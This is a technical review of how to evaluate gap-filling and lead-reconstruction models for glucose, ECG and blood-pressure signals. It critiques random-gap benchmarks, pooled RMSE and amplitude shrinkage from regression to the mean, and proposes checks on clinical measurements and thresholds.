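A patient-level split suits a model that hospitals will use on patients it wasn't trained on. A model that adapts to one person, such as a regression fitted to the hours before an electrode failed, can train on that person's earlier data if the test data come from a later period.

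New patients at the same hospital still share its monitors, filters and working habits. Testing on another hospital's recordings removes that advantage, as Lomoio and colleagues did when they tested their ECG network on data from Georgia and China. Retraining the model on the second hospital's data is a weaker test. *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed for glucose readings and then retrained on arterial pressure from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database. This shows that the design and training method also work on other data, but not that a network trained on one hospital's monitors works on another's.

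The training method used for glucose had to be changed before it beat a straight line at filling scattered gaps in pressure recordings. When Huang and colleagues trained the pressure network on artificial gaps designed for glucose, its error on scattered gaps was 5.47 mmHg, compared with 4.40 mmHg for a straight line. Training on a general mixture of single missing readings and longer blocks reduced the network's error to 4.30 mmHg.

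### Gaps that resemble real failures

Most research on filling gaps deletes samples at random, according to *Unveiling the Secrets* (2024). This makes the task far too easy in an ECG sampled 500 times a second, because a lone missing sample has a neighbour 2 milliseconds away on each side. On an R wave that climbs 0.05 mV per sample, a straight line between the neighbours is off by at most 0.05 mV, at the tip. But when an electrode loses contact for 10 seconds, the recording loses 5,000 samples in a row, covering about 12 heartbeats.

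Real failures also interrupt several channels at once. *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness* (Giesa, Zhumagambetov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 ways of filling gaps in heart rate, systolic and diastolic pressure, oxygen saturation and breathing rate. The data came from two intensive-care collections, MIMIC and HIRID, and from operations at the Charité hospital in Berlin. In all three datasets, systolic and diastolic pressure went missing together because one sensor measures both.

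To imitate this, the team treated each moment as one of 32 states (2⁵, since each of the five signs is either present or missing). They counted how often the real records moved from each state to each of the others, then used a Markov chain to draw artificial gaps step by step with the same frequencies. For comparison, they also deleted readings at random. The table shows the errors of linear interpolation and of an autoencoder that reads the recording in both directions. The scattered columns show normalised absolute errors and the realistic ones normalised RMSE, so the two methods can be compared only within the same type of gap.

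| Collection | Scattered gaps: line | Scattered gaps: network | Realistic gaps: line | Realistic gaps: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 2.1% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| HIRID | 4.5% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 18.7% |
| Charité | 5.8% | 2.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% |

The network was much more accurate than linear interpolation on scattered gaps and slightly less accurate on realistic ones. Giesa and colleagues suggest that after scattered deletions, the diastolic pressure often remains when the systolic is missing, so the network can estimate one from the other. Linear interpolation can't do this because it uses only the missing channel's own readings. One weakness of the benchmark is that it needs complete stretches as a reference. Only 14,286 of the 34,472 MIMIC patients had one, and the Charité stretches averaged about nine readings, which gives a network little data to work with.

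Sleep studies have the same problem. Pandey and colleagues removed one channel at a time, but if the electrode behind the right ear falls off, the four channels that use it fail together. The model then can't use the neighbouring channels that may have made the test easy.

The best method also varied between hospitals. Among methods that use only earlier readings, as a live bedside system must, a form of regression had a 22% lower RMSE in MIMIC than carrying the last value forward, but a slightly higher RMSE in HIRID.

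### Why readings go missing

The cause of a gap matters as well as its length. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three cases by what the probability of a missing value depends on.

| Type | Probability that a value is missing | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Doesn't depend on any of the data | A temperature sensor fails now and then |
| Missing at random | Depends only on recorded data | Oxygen saturation is hard to measure in patients with a low body temperature, which is on record |
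| Missing not at random | Depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything on record | A swimmer takes off the glucose sensor, and swimming lowers glucose |

The first two examples come from Giesa and colleagues and the third from *GLU*, a paper on software for analysing glucose readings. Gaps that are "missing at random" can be highly predictable, despite the name. A gap's type also depends on what the record contains. If the swimmer logs every swim, and glucose has no other effect on whether the sensor is on, the same gaps count as missing at random.

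Nobody can prove from the recorded data alone that values are missing because of their size, but there are clues. In *Biases in Glucose Metrics are Directly Related to Low Coverage*, Cichosz, Hartvig and colleagues (2026) analysed over 35 million days of glucose readings from 97,988 people. For the same person, time in range (the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL) was 0.07 to 0.13 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of the day's readings that was recorded. By that estimate, a day with half its readings missing has 3.5 to 6.5 points less time in range than a complete one. They suggest that people who neglect the sensor on some days also neglect their insulin and meals. If so, glucose control is probably worse during the missing hours than during the recorded ones.

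To test a model on gaps that occur because values are extreme, an evaluator has to hide extreme values. Huang and colleagues hid stretches where glucose was below 70 or above 150 mg/dL. Linear interpolation had an RMSE of 28.9 mg/dL on these gaps, 12.3 on gaps triggered by the wearer's activity, and 2.9 on readings missing completely at random. Part of this tenfold difference comes from gap length, because the random gaps were mostly single readings and the others were blocks.

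### Stable periods, meals and low glucose

*The Stationarity Bias* argues that glucose is stable most of the time, so random gaps mostly fall where a straight line fills them well, and average scores then make simple methods look better than they are. The paper separates stable periods from the rest.

They modelled gaps on those in DCLP3 and DCLP5, two clinical trials of automated insulin delivery. For each hour of the day, they estimated the chance that a gap begins. A gap is either a single lost reading or a longer interruption, whose length they drew from distributions fitted separately for day and night. Daytime gaps cluster around 120 minutes because a new sensor takes two hours to warm up. Hardly any exceed 240 minutes, the limit the team set. They added these gaps to complete recordings so that the networks would train on data with realistic gaps.

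For the scores, they placed further gaps in three kinds of period:

- **Stable periods.** These are 30-minute windows with all readings between 70 and 140 mg/dL, a range of less than 25 mg/dL, and no meal or mealtime insulin in the window or the hour before. The gaps cover 10, 20 or 30% of the recording.
- **After-meal peaks.** A gap of 3.5 to 4 hours surrounds the highest reading after a meal. One, two or three peaks are missing.
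- **Low glucose.** A one-hour gap surrounds a reading below 70 mg/dL.

The first two tests used recordings from PEDAP, a 13-week trial with 102 children aged 2 to 5, and a simulation of 100 adults. The third used a second simulation, in which patients overestimate their meals by 20 to 30%, the pump delivers too much insulin, and background insulin is then temporarily cut by 95%. The team compared eight neural networks with four simple ways of filling gaps: the mean, the median, the last value carried forward and linear interpolation. The networks also received the times of meals, the insulin doses and the time of day. The best network was SAITS, a Transformer that estimates the missing values and then refines its estimates.

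| Test | Line: RMSE (mg/dL) | SAITS: RMSE (mg/dL) | Line: DTW | SAITS: DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable periods, 30% missing, children | 2.75 | 6.10 | 4.48 | 9.04 |
| One after-meal peak, children | 57.56 | 52.17 | 240.59 | 186.48 |
| One after-meal peak, simulated adults | 53.08 | 55.23 | 228.89 | 182.89 |
| Low glucose, simulated adults | 33.76 | 23.26 | 92.52 | 66.38 |

In stable periods, straight-line interpolation was more than twice as accurate. Part of the "true" data for the children favours this method, because the team had already filled gaps of up to 30 minutes with straight lines. But its advantage was even larger on the simulated recordings, which contain no such repairs. With 30% missing, its error there was 1.83, against 6.82.

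The errors during lows matter most for insulin dosing. The line was 25.55 mg/dL too high on average, which would turn a reading of 60 into a normal 86. Someone who used the repaired record to adjust the pump could miss the low completely. SAITS was 14.08 mg/dL too high, which would still turn 60 into 74, above the limit of 70. Neither method restored the peaks. With three peaks missing in the simulation, the real readings averaged 177 mg/dL, compared with 135 for the line and 141 for SAITS.

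The team conclude that deep learning is essential during these events, but their results support that only for SAITS. With one peak missing in the children's recordings, the other seven networks all had a higher RMSE than linear interpolation, and four did worse than filling in the mean. Linear interpolation also did better on average when the gap around a peak was only one or two hours. Real daytime gaps cluster at two hours, so the 3.5 to 4 hour gaps in the main test are near the upper end of the real range.

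### The "RMSE Mirage"

The team use this name for cases where a low RMSE hides the loss of a signal's shape. A straight line across a missing peak can have an acceptable average error even though it leaves out the peak. Their main example is two missing peaks in the children's recordings, with networks trained on the unrepaired data. The RMSE was 49.05 for SAITS and 59.21 for the straight line, a difference of about 10, while the DTW distances were 165.60 and 261.82, a difference of about 96.

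These two differences aren't comparable, because DTW sums over the readings and RMSE averages over them. SAITS had a 17% lower RMSE and a 37% lower DTW distance, so it ranked first on both. The simulated after-meal peak in the table is a better example of the scores disagreeing, because there the line had a 4% lower RMSE while SAITS had a 20% lower DTW distance. But DTW can give a good score to a peak that comes at the wrong time, and the timing of a peak matters for insulin.

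The line's failure is also clear from RMSE when stable periods and peaks are scored separately. In the children's recordings, RMSE was 2.75 in stable periods and 57.56 at the peaks, 21 times as high. Averaging the two is the main reason RMSE can hide the failure.

### How one average hides a failure

Suppose a test has 1,000 missing readings, 950 from stable periods and 50 from after-meal peaks, and each method's errors match those measured in the children's recordings.

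| | Line | SAITS |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE on the 950 stable readings | 2.75 | 6.10 |
| RMSE on the 50 peak readings | 57.56 | 52.17 |
| Average of the two, weighted 95% to 5% | 5.49 | 8.40 |
| RMSE over all 1,000 readings | 13.1 | 13.1 |

The weighted average makes the line look a third better than SAITS. Averaging the RMSEs of the individual windows gives a number like this. The RMSE over all 1,000 readings is √(0.95 × 2.75² + 0.05 × 57.56²) = 13.1 for the line, and SAITS also gets 13.1. The methods then look equally good, although the line is twice as accurate in stable periods and SAITS is better at the peaks. A doctor could not tell from either figure that the line is typically off by 58 mg/dL after a meal.

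RMSE squares each error, so the rare large errors count heavily and the ranking depends on how many readings come from glucose peaks. If fewer than about 48 of the 1,000 readings come from peaks, linear interpolation has the lower pooled RMSE. Above that number, SAITS has the lower RMSE. Including more patients with unstable glucose can therefore reverse a benchmark's ranking even if the methods stay the same.

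The 95% figure is only an illustration and is probably much too high for these children. On the children's recordings, the team could not run the stable test with half of the readings missing, because too few windows met their definition of stable. This weakens their claim that stable periods dominate, at least for this group, but not the case for scoring the periods separately.

### How far the earlier benchmarks conflict

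The Virginia team were responding to studies in which simple methods had beaten deep learning methods. In *Benchmarking Missing Data Imputation Methods for Time Series Using Real-World Test Cases*, Toye, Celik and Kleinberg (2025) tested 12 methods on glucose and heart rate data, and linear interpolation had the lowest RMSE for all three types of missing data. The Virginia team also cite a 2024 comparison by Kuang and colleagues, in which hot-deck imputation, which copies values from similar records, consistently beat neural networks including SAITS.

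Pooling explains only some of the disagreement. When glucose readings go missing because of their value, the gaps fall mostly on highs and lows, and Toye and colleagues found that the line did better there too. The choice of networks seems to matter more. Huang and colleagues repeated this kind of test on 352 new people and found that two older networks, M-RNN and GP-VAE, did far worse than the line. Their own network beat the line by 9% on readings missing completely at random, 16% on those missing at random and 19% on those missing because of their value.

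The results for SAITS are harder to reconcile. Huang and colleagues found that it was less accurate than the line on after-meal gaps, with an RMSE of 21.3 mg/dL against 17.0. The line's error was about 58 in the Virginia test, so the Virginia gaps were probably much harder to fill. The Virginia networks also received meal times and insulin doses, and the patients in that test were young children on insulin. Any of these differences could have reversed the ranking.

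A network's advantage also shrinks when it is compared with a better simple method. On single gaps of 15 to 60 minutes, the network of Huang and colleagues had an average RMSE of 5.69 mg/dL, compared with 6.34 for a straight line and 5.81 for Akima interpolation, which draws a smooth curve through the surrounding readings. The network's error was therefore 10% lower than the straight line's but only 2% lower than Akima's, and at 15 minutes Akima was slightly more accurate. The evidence for networks is strongest for gaps of several hours across a meal or a glucose low, and weak for short gaps and stable periods.

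Cichosz, Kronborg and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of CGM Metrics*, tested whether to fill gaps at all. They deleted 5 to 50% of the readings from 933 two-week glucose profiles of 468 people, then compared leaving the gaps out with five ways of filling them. They concluded that leaving gaps out and one of the filling methods did better than the others "in certain scenarios", and that no method made up for large losses. The Virginia team cite the study for the broader claim that leaving gaps out is often more accurate.

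This doesn't contradict the Virginia results, because the two studies scored different things. Cichosz and colleagues scored summary figures such as time below range, whereas a gap left empty has no curve to compare with the true one. An empty gap doesn't help a doctor who wants to see what happened after lunch. Leaving the gap empty can also distort the summary figures if readings are missing because they were high or low. Suppose a patient spends 20 hours of a day in range and 4 above it, a true time in range of 83%. If the sensor is off for 2 of the 4 high hours, leaving the gap out gives 20 hours out of 22, or 91%.

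## Measuring amplitude errors that a good shape can hide

In the glucose tests, both the straight line and the best network underestimated the after-meal peaks and overestimated the lows. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "regression to the mean", and it affects any model that estimates a value from incomplete information. In an ECG, it makes tall waves too short and small waves too tall without moving them, so a reader sees nothing odd in the trace.

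### Why predicted amplitudes shrink

Suppose two patients have identical recordings from lead I, but the R wave in chest lead V3 is 600 µV high in one and 1,200 µV in the other. A model that receives only lead I has to give both patients the same V3. If the two heights are equally likely, predicting their average, 900 µV, gives the lowest expected squared error. That prediction is off by 300 µV for each patient, a mean squared error of 90,000 µV², and it removes the difference between them.

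The amount of spread that disappears follows an exact rule. The variance of the true heights splits into two parts:

variance of true heights = variance of the best predictions + variance left among patients with the same input

The last term is also the mean squared error of the best predictions. R², the share of the variance that a prediction explains, is 1 minus that error divided by the variance of the true heights. It follows that:

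variance of the best predictions = R² × variance of the true heights

The predicted heights therefore have a standard deviation R times that of the true heights, where R is the correlation between the two. A model with an R² of 0.25 predicts heights with half the true spread. To keep 90% of the spread, it needs an R² of 0.81.

The shrunken value is the best single guess, because among all patients for whom an ideal model predicts 900 µV, the true wave heights average 900 µV. Reading it as a measurement can mislead a clinician, though, because the errors are largest for patients with the most unusual waves.

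### What it costs to restore the spread

A model can restore the spread by drawing one of the compatible signals at random. In the example, it would give each patient 600 or 1,200 µV with equal probability, and over many patients the heights would vary as much as real ones. But half of the draws would miss by 600 µV, so the average squared error would be 180,000 µV², twice the error from predicting the average height. This doubling holds generally because the true height and the draw are independent picks from the same set of possibilities, and the expected squared difference between two such picks is twice the variance of the set.

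The table compares four ways of predicting a wave whose height follows a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 µV and a standard deviation of 400 µV. The input explains 25% of the variance in height.

| Prediction | Standard deviation of the outputs (µV) | RMSE (µV) | Average output for patients with a true height of 1,800 µV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average for everyone | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Average of the compatible heights | 200 | 346 | 1,200 |
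| One compatible height, drawn at random | 400 | 490 | 1,200 |
| Average of the compatible heights, with its distance from 1,000 doubled | 400 | 400 | 1,400 |

The random draws have the correct spread, and the correct share of them exceeds 1,800 µV, but most of those tall waves go to the wrong patients. Only about 7% of the patients whose real wave exceeds 1,800 µV would get a generated wave that tall. Stretching the average raises this to about 18%. Both results are poor because neither method adds information about the patient.

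Image researchers call this conflict the perception-distortion trade-off. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) studied programs that restore damaged images. Distortion is the average difference between the restored and original images, and perceptual quality is how hard it is to tell restored images from real ones. The paper proved that close to the limit of what is possible, a program can improve one only by worsening the other. This holds for every measure of distortion, so replacing squared error with another score doesn't remove the conflict. The paper also proved that perfect realism requires at most twice the lowest achievable squared error.

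Their tests fit the theory. They trained a GAN to clean up noisy images of digits and gradually gave more weight to realism in its training. The outputs went from blurry but accurate to sharp but inaccurate. Among 16 programs that enlarge photographs, the most realistic ones had an RMSE nearly √2 times the lowest, or nearly twice the squared error. This implies that generated ECGs that are better at fooling cardiologists can have a higher RMSE, so a study should report both measures.

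A random draw is usually not the cheapest way to get realistic outputs. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the lowest squared error that a method can reach for a given degree of realism:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

Here D* is the squared error of the best average prediction, and P* is the distance between the distribution of those predictions and that of real signals. P is the distance the user will accept, up to P*. For the bell curve in the table, D* is 120,000 µV² and P* is the difference between the two standard deviations, 200 µV. With perfect realism (P = 0), the squared error is then 160,000 µV², the same as for the stretched average, whereas a random draw has a squared error of 240,000 µV². Freirich and colleagues also showed that the best method for any degree of realism in between is a weighted average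 of the outputs at P = 0 and P = P*.

A diffusion model can score worse than a regression network with the same design, as in the ECG tests by Lomoio and colleagues, because it is meant to draw one signal compatible with the input, while the regression network predicts the average of such signals. If the average prediction has a correlation of R with the real signal, a random draw has a correlation of only R². The regression network had a median correlation of 0.914, so perfect draws should score roughly 0.914² = 0.84. The diffusion model scored 0.862 with six steps, which may mean that its outputs varied somewhat less than they should.

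Such under-dispersion is a known fault. According to *PRISM* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a related family of generative models, a sampler with the correct mean has a squared error equal to that of the average prediction plus the variance of the sampler's outputs for a given input. If that variance falls to zero, the sampler simply returns the average prediction. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a diffusion model preserves amplitudes, and has to measure the spread of its outputs.

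### A test with 952 normal ECGs

In *Evaluating the feasibility of 12-lead electrocardiogram reconstruction from limited leads*, Presacan, Dorobanţiu and colleagues (2025) measured the shrinkage directly. They took the ECGs of the 9,514 people in PTB-XL whose recordings cardiologists had labelled normal, and used 7,611 for training, 951 for choosing the final model and 952 for testing. The people were 2 to 95 years old, with a mean age of 53. From lead I, one GAN generated lead II and the six chest leads. From leads I and II, another generated only the chest leads.

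The generator was trained to produce ECGs that a second network would classify as real, while keeping the average absolute error low. Minimising absolute error favours the median of the compatible signals, which is a typical signal much like the average. A plain network trained on squared error alone did slightly worse than the GAN.

GE Healthcare's 12SL, a commercial program, measured the waves in the real and generated ECGs. The table shows the height of the R wave in four chest leads, as mean ± standard deviation in microvolts. The last column is the real standard deviation times the square root of R², which is the spread that an ideal average prediction with the same R² would have.

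| Lead | Real ECGs | Generated from lead I | R² between real and generated heights | Spread of an ideal average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 161 ± 124 | 135 ± 51 | 0.16 | 50 |
| V2 | 504 ± 306 | 329 ± 87 | 0.07 | 81 |
| V3 | 856 ± 477 | 726 ± 132 | 0.05 | 107 |
| V6 | 1,073 ± 325 | 1,106 ± 192 | 0.09 | 98 |

In V1 and V2, the generated heights varied about as much as the theory predicts. The network had very little information about these heights and shrank them accordingly. In V6, they varied twice as much as their accuracy justified. The mean heights were also too low in V1 to V3. The absolute-error loss may be one reason, since it favors the median, which lies below the mean in a distribution with a long upper tail.

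The generated R-wave heights were close to guesses, with an R² of 0.05, but the score for the whole trace looks far better. In V3, the RMSE was 136 µV and the real signal's standard deviation was 231 µV, which gives a skill score of about 0.65 against a flat line. Lead I shows when each beat occurs, and placing a typical V3 beat at those times matches most of the curve. Timing measurements were good for the same reason, with an R² of 0.97 for the interval between beats and 0.91 for the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave.

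The V3 amplitudes were slightly less accurate than a constant guess. The figures imply that the errors had a standard deviation of about 466 µV around an average of −130 µV, which gives an RMSE of 483 µV. Guessing 856 µV for all 952 people would have given an RMSE of 477 µV.

### Where the 0.92 comes from

Presacan and colleagues also plotted the error in each wave's height against the true height. This is a variant of the Bland-Altman plot, which shows the difference between two measurements against their size. It also marks the average difference (the bias) and the range that holds about 95% of the differences (the limits of agreement). The generated R waves tended to be too tall when the true wave was short and too short when it was tall. In lead V3, the R² between error and true height was 0.92.

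This figure follows from the ones in the table. Call the standard deviation of the real heights s, that of the generated heights g, and the correlation between the two r. The squared correlation between the error and the true height is then:

(r × g − s)² / (g² + s² − 2 × r × g × s)

For V3, s is 477, g is 132 and r is √0.05 = 0.224. The numerator is (29.5 − 477)², or about 200,200. The denominator is 17,424 + 227,529 − 28,158, or about 216,800. Their ratio is 0.92.

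The 0.92 therefore follows from the low R² and the narrow spread, and adds no separate evidence. It also looks worse than it is. An ideal average prediction with an R² of 0.05 would score 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 on this test, and a perfect random draw would score about 0.48. The team write that errors should be independent of the amplitude. This is reasonable for a sensor, whose noise doesn't depend on the patient, but a model working from incomplete information can't achieve it without exaggerating the differences between patients. The plot is still useful because it shows that the generated height behaves like a prediction, and a doctor shouldn't read it as a measurement.

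### False ST shifts and leads that agree too well

The ST errors were large for people with normal hearts. In V2, generated from lead I, 5% of the ECGs had an ST level at least 230 µV too low, and another 5% had one at least 98 µV too high. With leads I and II as input, these figures were 171 µV and 142 µV, respectively. A shift of 100 µV (0.1 mV) counts as abnormal, so some of these traces would suggest a disease that the person didn't have.

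The range of these errors is almost twice as wide as the paper's means, standard deviations and R² for the middle of the ST segment imply. The software can measure the segment at several points, which may explain the difference. This mismatch leaves some doubt about the exact size of the ST errors, but not about the shrinkage, because the generated ST levels in V2 also had only about half the spread of the real ones (34 µV against 66 µV).

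The height of the R wave in lead I also explained more of the variance in V3 in generated ECGs (49%) than in real ones (4%). A taller R wave in lead I goes with a slightly taller one in V3, and the GAN learned this link well. For each standard deviation of lead I, the R wave in V3 rises by 0.2 × 477 = 95 µV in real ECGs and by 0.7 × 132 = 92 µV in generated ones. But the GAN left out most of the variation around this trend, which comes from features of the heart and chest that lead I doesn't record. The two generated leads therefore agree much better than two real leads would, and a clinician could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

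Presacan and colleagues conclude that such ECGs are unsuitable for clinical use. They warn that a heart attack in a part of the heart that lead I doesn't pick up would appear with normal ST segments. They didn't test this on patients with heart attacks, but it would be expected from a network trained only on normal ECGs.

### A procedure for finding shrinkage

The same checks work for any signal whose amplitude matters, such as the peaks of a pressure wave or the slow waves of an EEG.

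1. Convert the generated signal to physical units, using only numbers that would be available for a new patient.
2. Run the same software on the real and generated signals, and record the height of each wave for each patient. A comparison of all samples mostly compares the flat stretches between waves.
3. Compare the means and standard deviations of the heights. In V3 the generated spread was 28% of the real one.
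4. Calculate the correlation r between the generated and true heights. If the ratio of the spreads is close to r, the model is predicting averages. If the ratio is close to 1 and r is low, the heights look right as a group but belong to the wrong patients.
5. Plot the error against the true height and fit a straight line. Its slope equals r × g/s − 1, so 0 means no shrinkage and −1 means that the output ignores the patient's true height.
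6. Plot the error again, this time against the average of the true and generated heights, which is the usual form of the Bland-Altman plot. The slope is now 0 whenever the two spreads are equal.
7. Compare the correlations between channels in the real and the generated signals.

Both plots are necessary, as the bell-curve example shows.

| Prediction | Ratio of spreads | Correlation with true height | Slope against true height | Slope against the average of the two |
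|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the compatible heights | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.75 | −0.86 |
| Random draw | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Stretched average | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| R wave in V3, generated from lead I | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.94 | −1.54 |

The average and the random draw have the same slope against the true height, although the average has lost half the spread and the random draw has lost none. The plot against the mean of the two heights distinguishes them, but it shows no fault in the random draw. Only the correlation reveals that the random draw's errors are larger.

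Significance tests are less helpful than the ratio of spreads and the slopes, which show how large the problem is. Presacan and colleagues tested whether the means and variances differed, but with 952 ECGs even a small difference is significant. The mean R wave in V6 was only 33 µV (3%) too high, yet the p-value was 0.001.

Recordings generated from scratch have no true amplitudes to compare with, but comparing their spread of amplitudes and their correlations between channels with those of real recordings still works. If R-wave heights in a batch of generated ECGs vary a third as much as in real ones, the batch contains few of the extreme cases that a program may need to learn from.

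### Would more information or a better network help?

Presacan and colleagues trained a GAN only on normal ECGs to reconstruct all 12 leads from lead I alone. They describe this as mathematically impossible, because one lead records the heart's electrical activity along a single direction and the activity has three dimensions. Yet their GAN clearly outperformed linear regression. They attribute this to age, sex and build, which affect all the leads and which a network can partly detect in lead I. This information improves the estimate by making it typical of a narrower group, such as slim young men, but the result still regresses to that group's mean.

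The paper's summary that a second limb lead didn't help is true for V3, where the R² for R-wave height rose only from 0.05 to 0.06, but not for V6, on the left side of the chest, where it rose from 0.09 to 0.47. How much the amplitudes shrink therefore depends on the lead, so a single verdict on "12-lead reconstruction" hides differences between leads.

The most obvious remedy is to record a chest lead too. In *Deep learning model for ECG reconstruction reveals the information content*, Gradowski and Buchner (2025) trained 25 versions of one network on PTB-XL, each with different input leads. They tested these versions on 7,061 segments from another collection, in which most patients had heart disease. Adding V3 to leads I and II helped more than adding any other single chest lead, and V2 with V4 was the best pair. V3 was also the hardest lead to rebuild from the limb leads, which fits its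 low R² in the GAN study.

They scored the networks only by squared error and report that the networks still reproduced the height of the R wave poorly. They suspect the causes are the low sampling rate, 125 samples a second, and a loss function that gives little weight to narrow peaks. The sampling rate can't explain much, because they reduced the real ECGs to the same rate before the comparison, and the GAN's R waves shrank even at 500 samples a second. Regression to the mean would produce the same error, and a plot of error against true height would have shown whether it was a cause.

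A model fitted to one patient's earlier 12-lead ECG can learn that patient's proportions. The review *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG* cites a study in which such models reached average correlations of 0.983 to 0.994, depending on the number of recorded leads, compared with 0.926 to 0.963 for models fitted to a whole population. Correlation ignores overall size, but fitting to the patient should help with size too, because the earlier ECG shows how tall the patient's V3 normally is. The model can still miss changes in V3 that occurred after that ECG was recorded.

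### Training on the diagnosis

Youssef and Singla (2026), in *Pathology-Aware Multi-View Contrastive Learning for Patient-Independent ECG Reconstruction*, try to counter regression to the mean, which they attribute to differences in anatomy. The shape of the chest and the position of the heart affect each lead, but the model doesn't receive this information, so it averages across patients. They train one network to represent each ECG as 128 numbers, with similar numbers for ECGs that share a diagnosis. A second network then reconstructs V1 and V3 to V6 from leads I, II and V2 and those 128 numbers.

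The addition reduced the average RMSE from 0.092 to 0.082 mV, or 12%, and raised R² from 0.683 to 0.749. This 12% is more reliable than the paper's headline figure, a 76% lower RMSE than an earlier model (0.084 mV against 0.349). The earlier model's error was probably in different units, because the R² values for that comparison, 0.752 and 0.707, would imply an RMSE only about 8% lower if both teams had used the same scale.

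Youssef and Singla also overstate the theory when they write that the 128 numbers reduce the uncertainty about the missing leads. For a new patient, the network calculates these numbers from the same three recorded leads, so they add no information. They can help a network of limited size use the information better, which would explain the 12%, but they don't reduce the lowest error it could reach. The second network also receives each recorded lead scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so it can get only indirect information about the size of the patient's real V2. The team measured the error in millivolts over whole traces and did not report the heights of individual waves.

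Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From one to twelve*, trained a network to rebuild the other 11 leads from lead I and classify the diagnosis at the same time. Adding the classification task barely improved the waveform, raising the correlation from 0.663 to 0.673. In their Bland-Altman analysis, the bias was below 0.003 mV in every lead, which they take as a sign of no systematic voltage drift.

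A near-zero bias is weak evidence, though, because a flat line at each lead's average would have no bias either. The limits of agreement are more informative, and in V3 they ran from −0.51 to +0.50 mV, five times the size of an abnormal ST shift. They cover every sample, including the quiet stretches between beats, so the errors at the R peak are probably larger. The team converted the signals back to millivolts using each recording's own mean and standard deviation. If they calculated these from all 12 leads, the comparison used amplitude information that a smartwatch wouldn't have. Hu and colleagues say that the rebuilt chest leads aren't good enough for detailed screening for heart attacks with ST elevation.

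A classifier's score can't show whether a generated signal has the right amplitude if amplitude was removed from the classifier's input. Guan and colleagues rebuilt ECGs from leads II, V1 and V5 and z-scored every lead before classification. For a thickened left ventricle diagnosed by voltage, the AUROC was 0.631 on the rebuilt ECGs and 0.712 on the three recorded leads alone. It was only 0.616 on the original 12-lead ECGs, even though these contain all the voltages that cardiologists use for this diagnosis, so z-scoring had evidently removed that information.

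### Separating shape from size

*LVCG* (2026), on rebuilding ECGs from three or five leads, argues that the timing and shape of the segments describe clinical quality better than deviations in amplitude alone. It still reports the error in ST-level amplitude, in millivolts. This helps, but an average error doesn't reveal shrinkage toward typical values, because a model that gave everyone a typical ST level would also have a low average error on mostly normal ECGs. With five input leads, the R peaks were also off by 374 milliseconds on average, so the software may often have compared the ST level at the wrong point in the beat.

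*Shape and amplitude decoupling in pulsatile physiological signal synthesis and its evaluation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes VABAM, a model that handles shape and amplitude separately. It works on 10-second windows of a single channel, either an ECG or an arterial pressure wave. Filters split the signal into slow and fast components, one set of numbers encodes the shape, and the filters' cut-off frequency controls the amplitude. The researchers compared VABAM with seven other models, training on one hospital dataset and testing on another.

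On a measure of amplitude control that runs from 0 to 1, VABAM scored 0.84 to 0.93 and the diffusion models scored 0.03 to 0.16. The diffusion models still preserved shape well, scoring 0.56 to 0.95.

Despite its name, the measure records only whether the power at each frequency rises and falls in a consistent order as the user turns the control, not how many millivolts or mmHg the signal changes by. The shape score also hides overall size, because it uses spectra that add up to 1. A filter cut-off is an odd control for size, because removing the fast components of an ECG both lowers and widens the QRS complex. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume shape and amplitude are separable, which may not be true of real physiology.

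VABAM could be useful for making variants of a recording, such as pressure waves with smaller pulses for training an alarm. It doesn't solve the missing-lead problem, because an amplitude control helps only if the input indicates where to set it. Predicting the size of V3 separately from its shape would leave the same uncertainty about the patient, and the best guess would shrink by the same rule.

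| Study | Input | Measurement of size |
|---|---|---|
| Presacan and colleagues | Lead I, or I and II | Height of each wave for each patient, in µV |
| Gradowski and Buchner | One or two limb leads, with up to two chest leads | Squared error over the whole trace |
| Youssef and Singla | I, II and V2 | RMSE over the whole trace, in mV |
| Hu and colleagues | Lead I | Bias and limits of agreement over all samples, in mV |
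| *LVCG* | Three or five leads | Average error in the ST level, in mV |
| Kim and colleagues | One ECG or pressure channel | Order of the changes in spectral power, without physical units |

Of these studies, only the one on normal ECGs compared the spread of wave heights in real and generated ECGs, and its networks received no chest lead. Adding a recorded chest lead to the input should reduce the shrinkage, since it raises R², but no one has measured how much of the real spread it would restore. Presacan and colleagues have published their wave measurements and plotting code, so a team with a better model could run the same comparison.

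## Checking the measurements and thresholds that clinicians use

Doctors usually act on a few numbers taken from a waveform, such as the ST level, the mean pressure or the count of oxygen drops per hour, and on which side of a limit each number falls. An error of 0.05 mV in the ST level makes no difference to a patient whose true level is 0.02 mV, but it can create a false sign of a heart attack in a patient at 0.08 mV. An evaluator therefore has to take the same numbers from the generated signal and count the patients who end up in the wrong category.

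### From waveform to category

The check has four steps.

1. Restore the physical units, as in the search for shrunken amplitudes. Without them, an evaluator can't test any limit in millivolts or mmHg.
2. Run the same measurement program, with the same settings, on the real and the generated signals. Run it also on two neighbouring stretches of the real recording, because the difference between those two shows how much the measurement varies without any model. Count the traces on which the program fails. Leaving them out flatters the model, since its worst traces are the likeliest to fail.
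3. Compare each patient's error with a tolerance chosen in advance, and report the share of patients outside it. An average error of 0.02 mV can include 5% of patients with errors of 0.2 mV.
4. Put each patient into a clinical category twice, once from each signal, and count the changes in both directions. Missed cases and false alarms have different costs, so a single agreement figure isn't enough.

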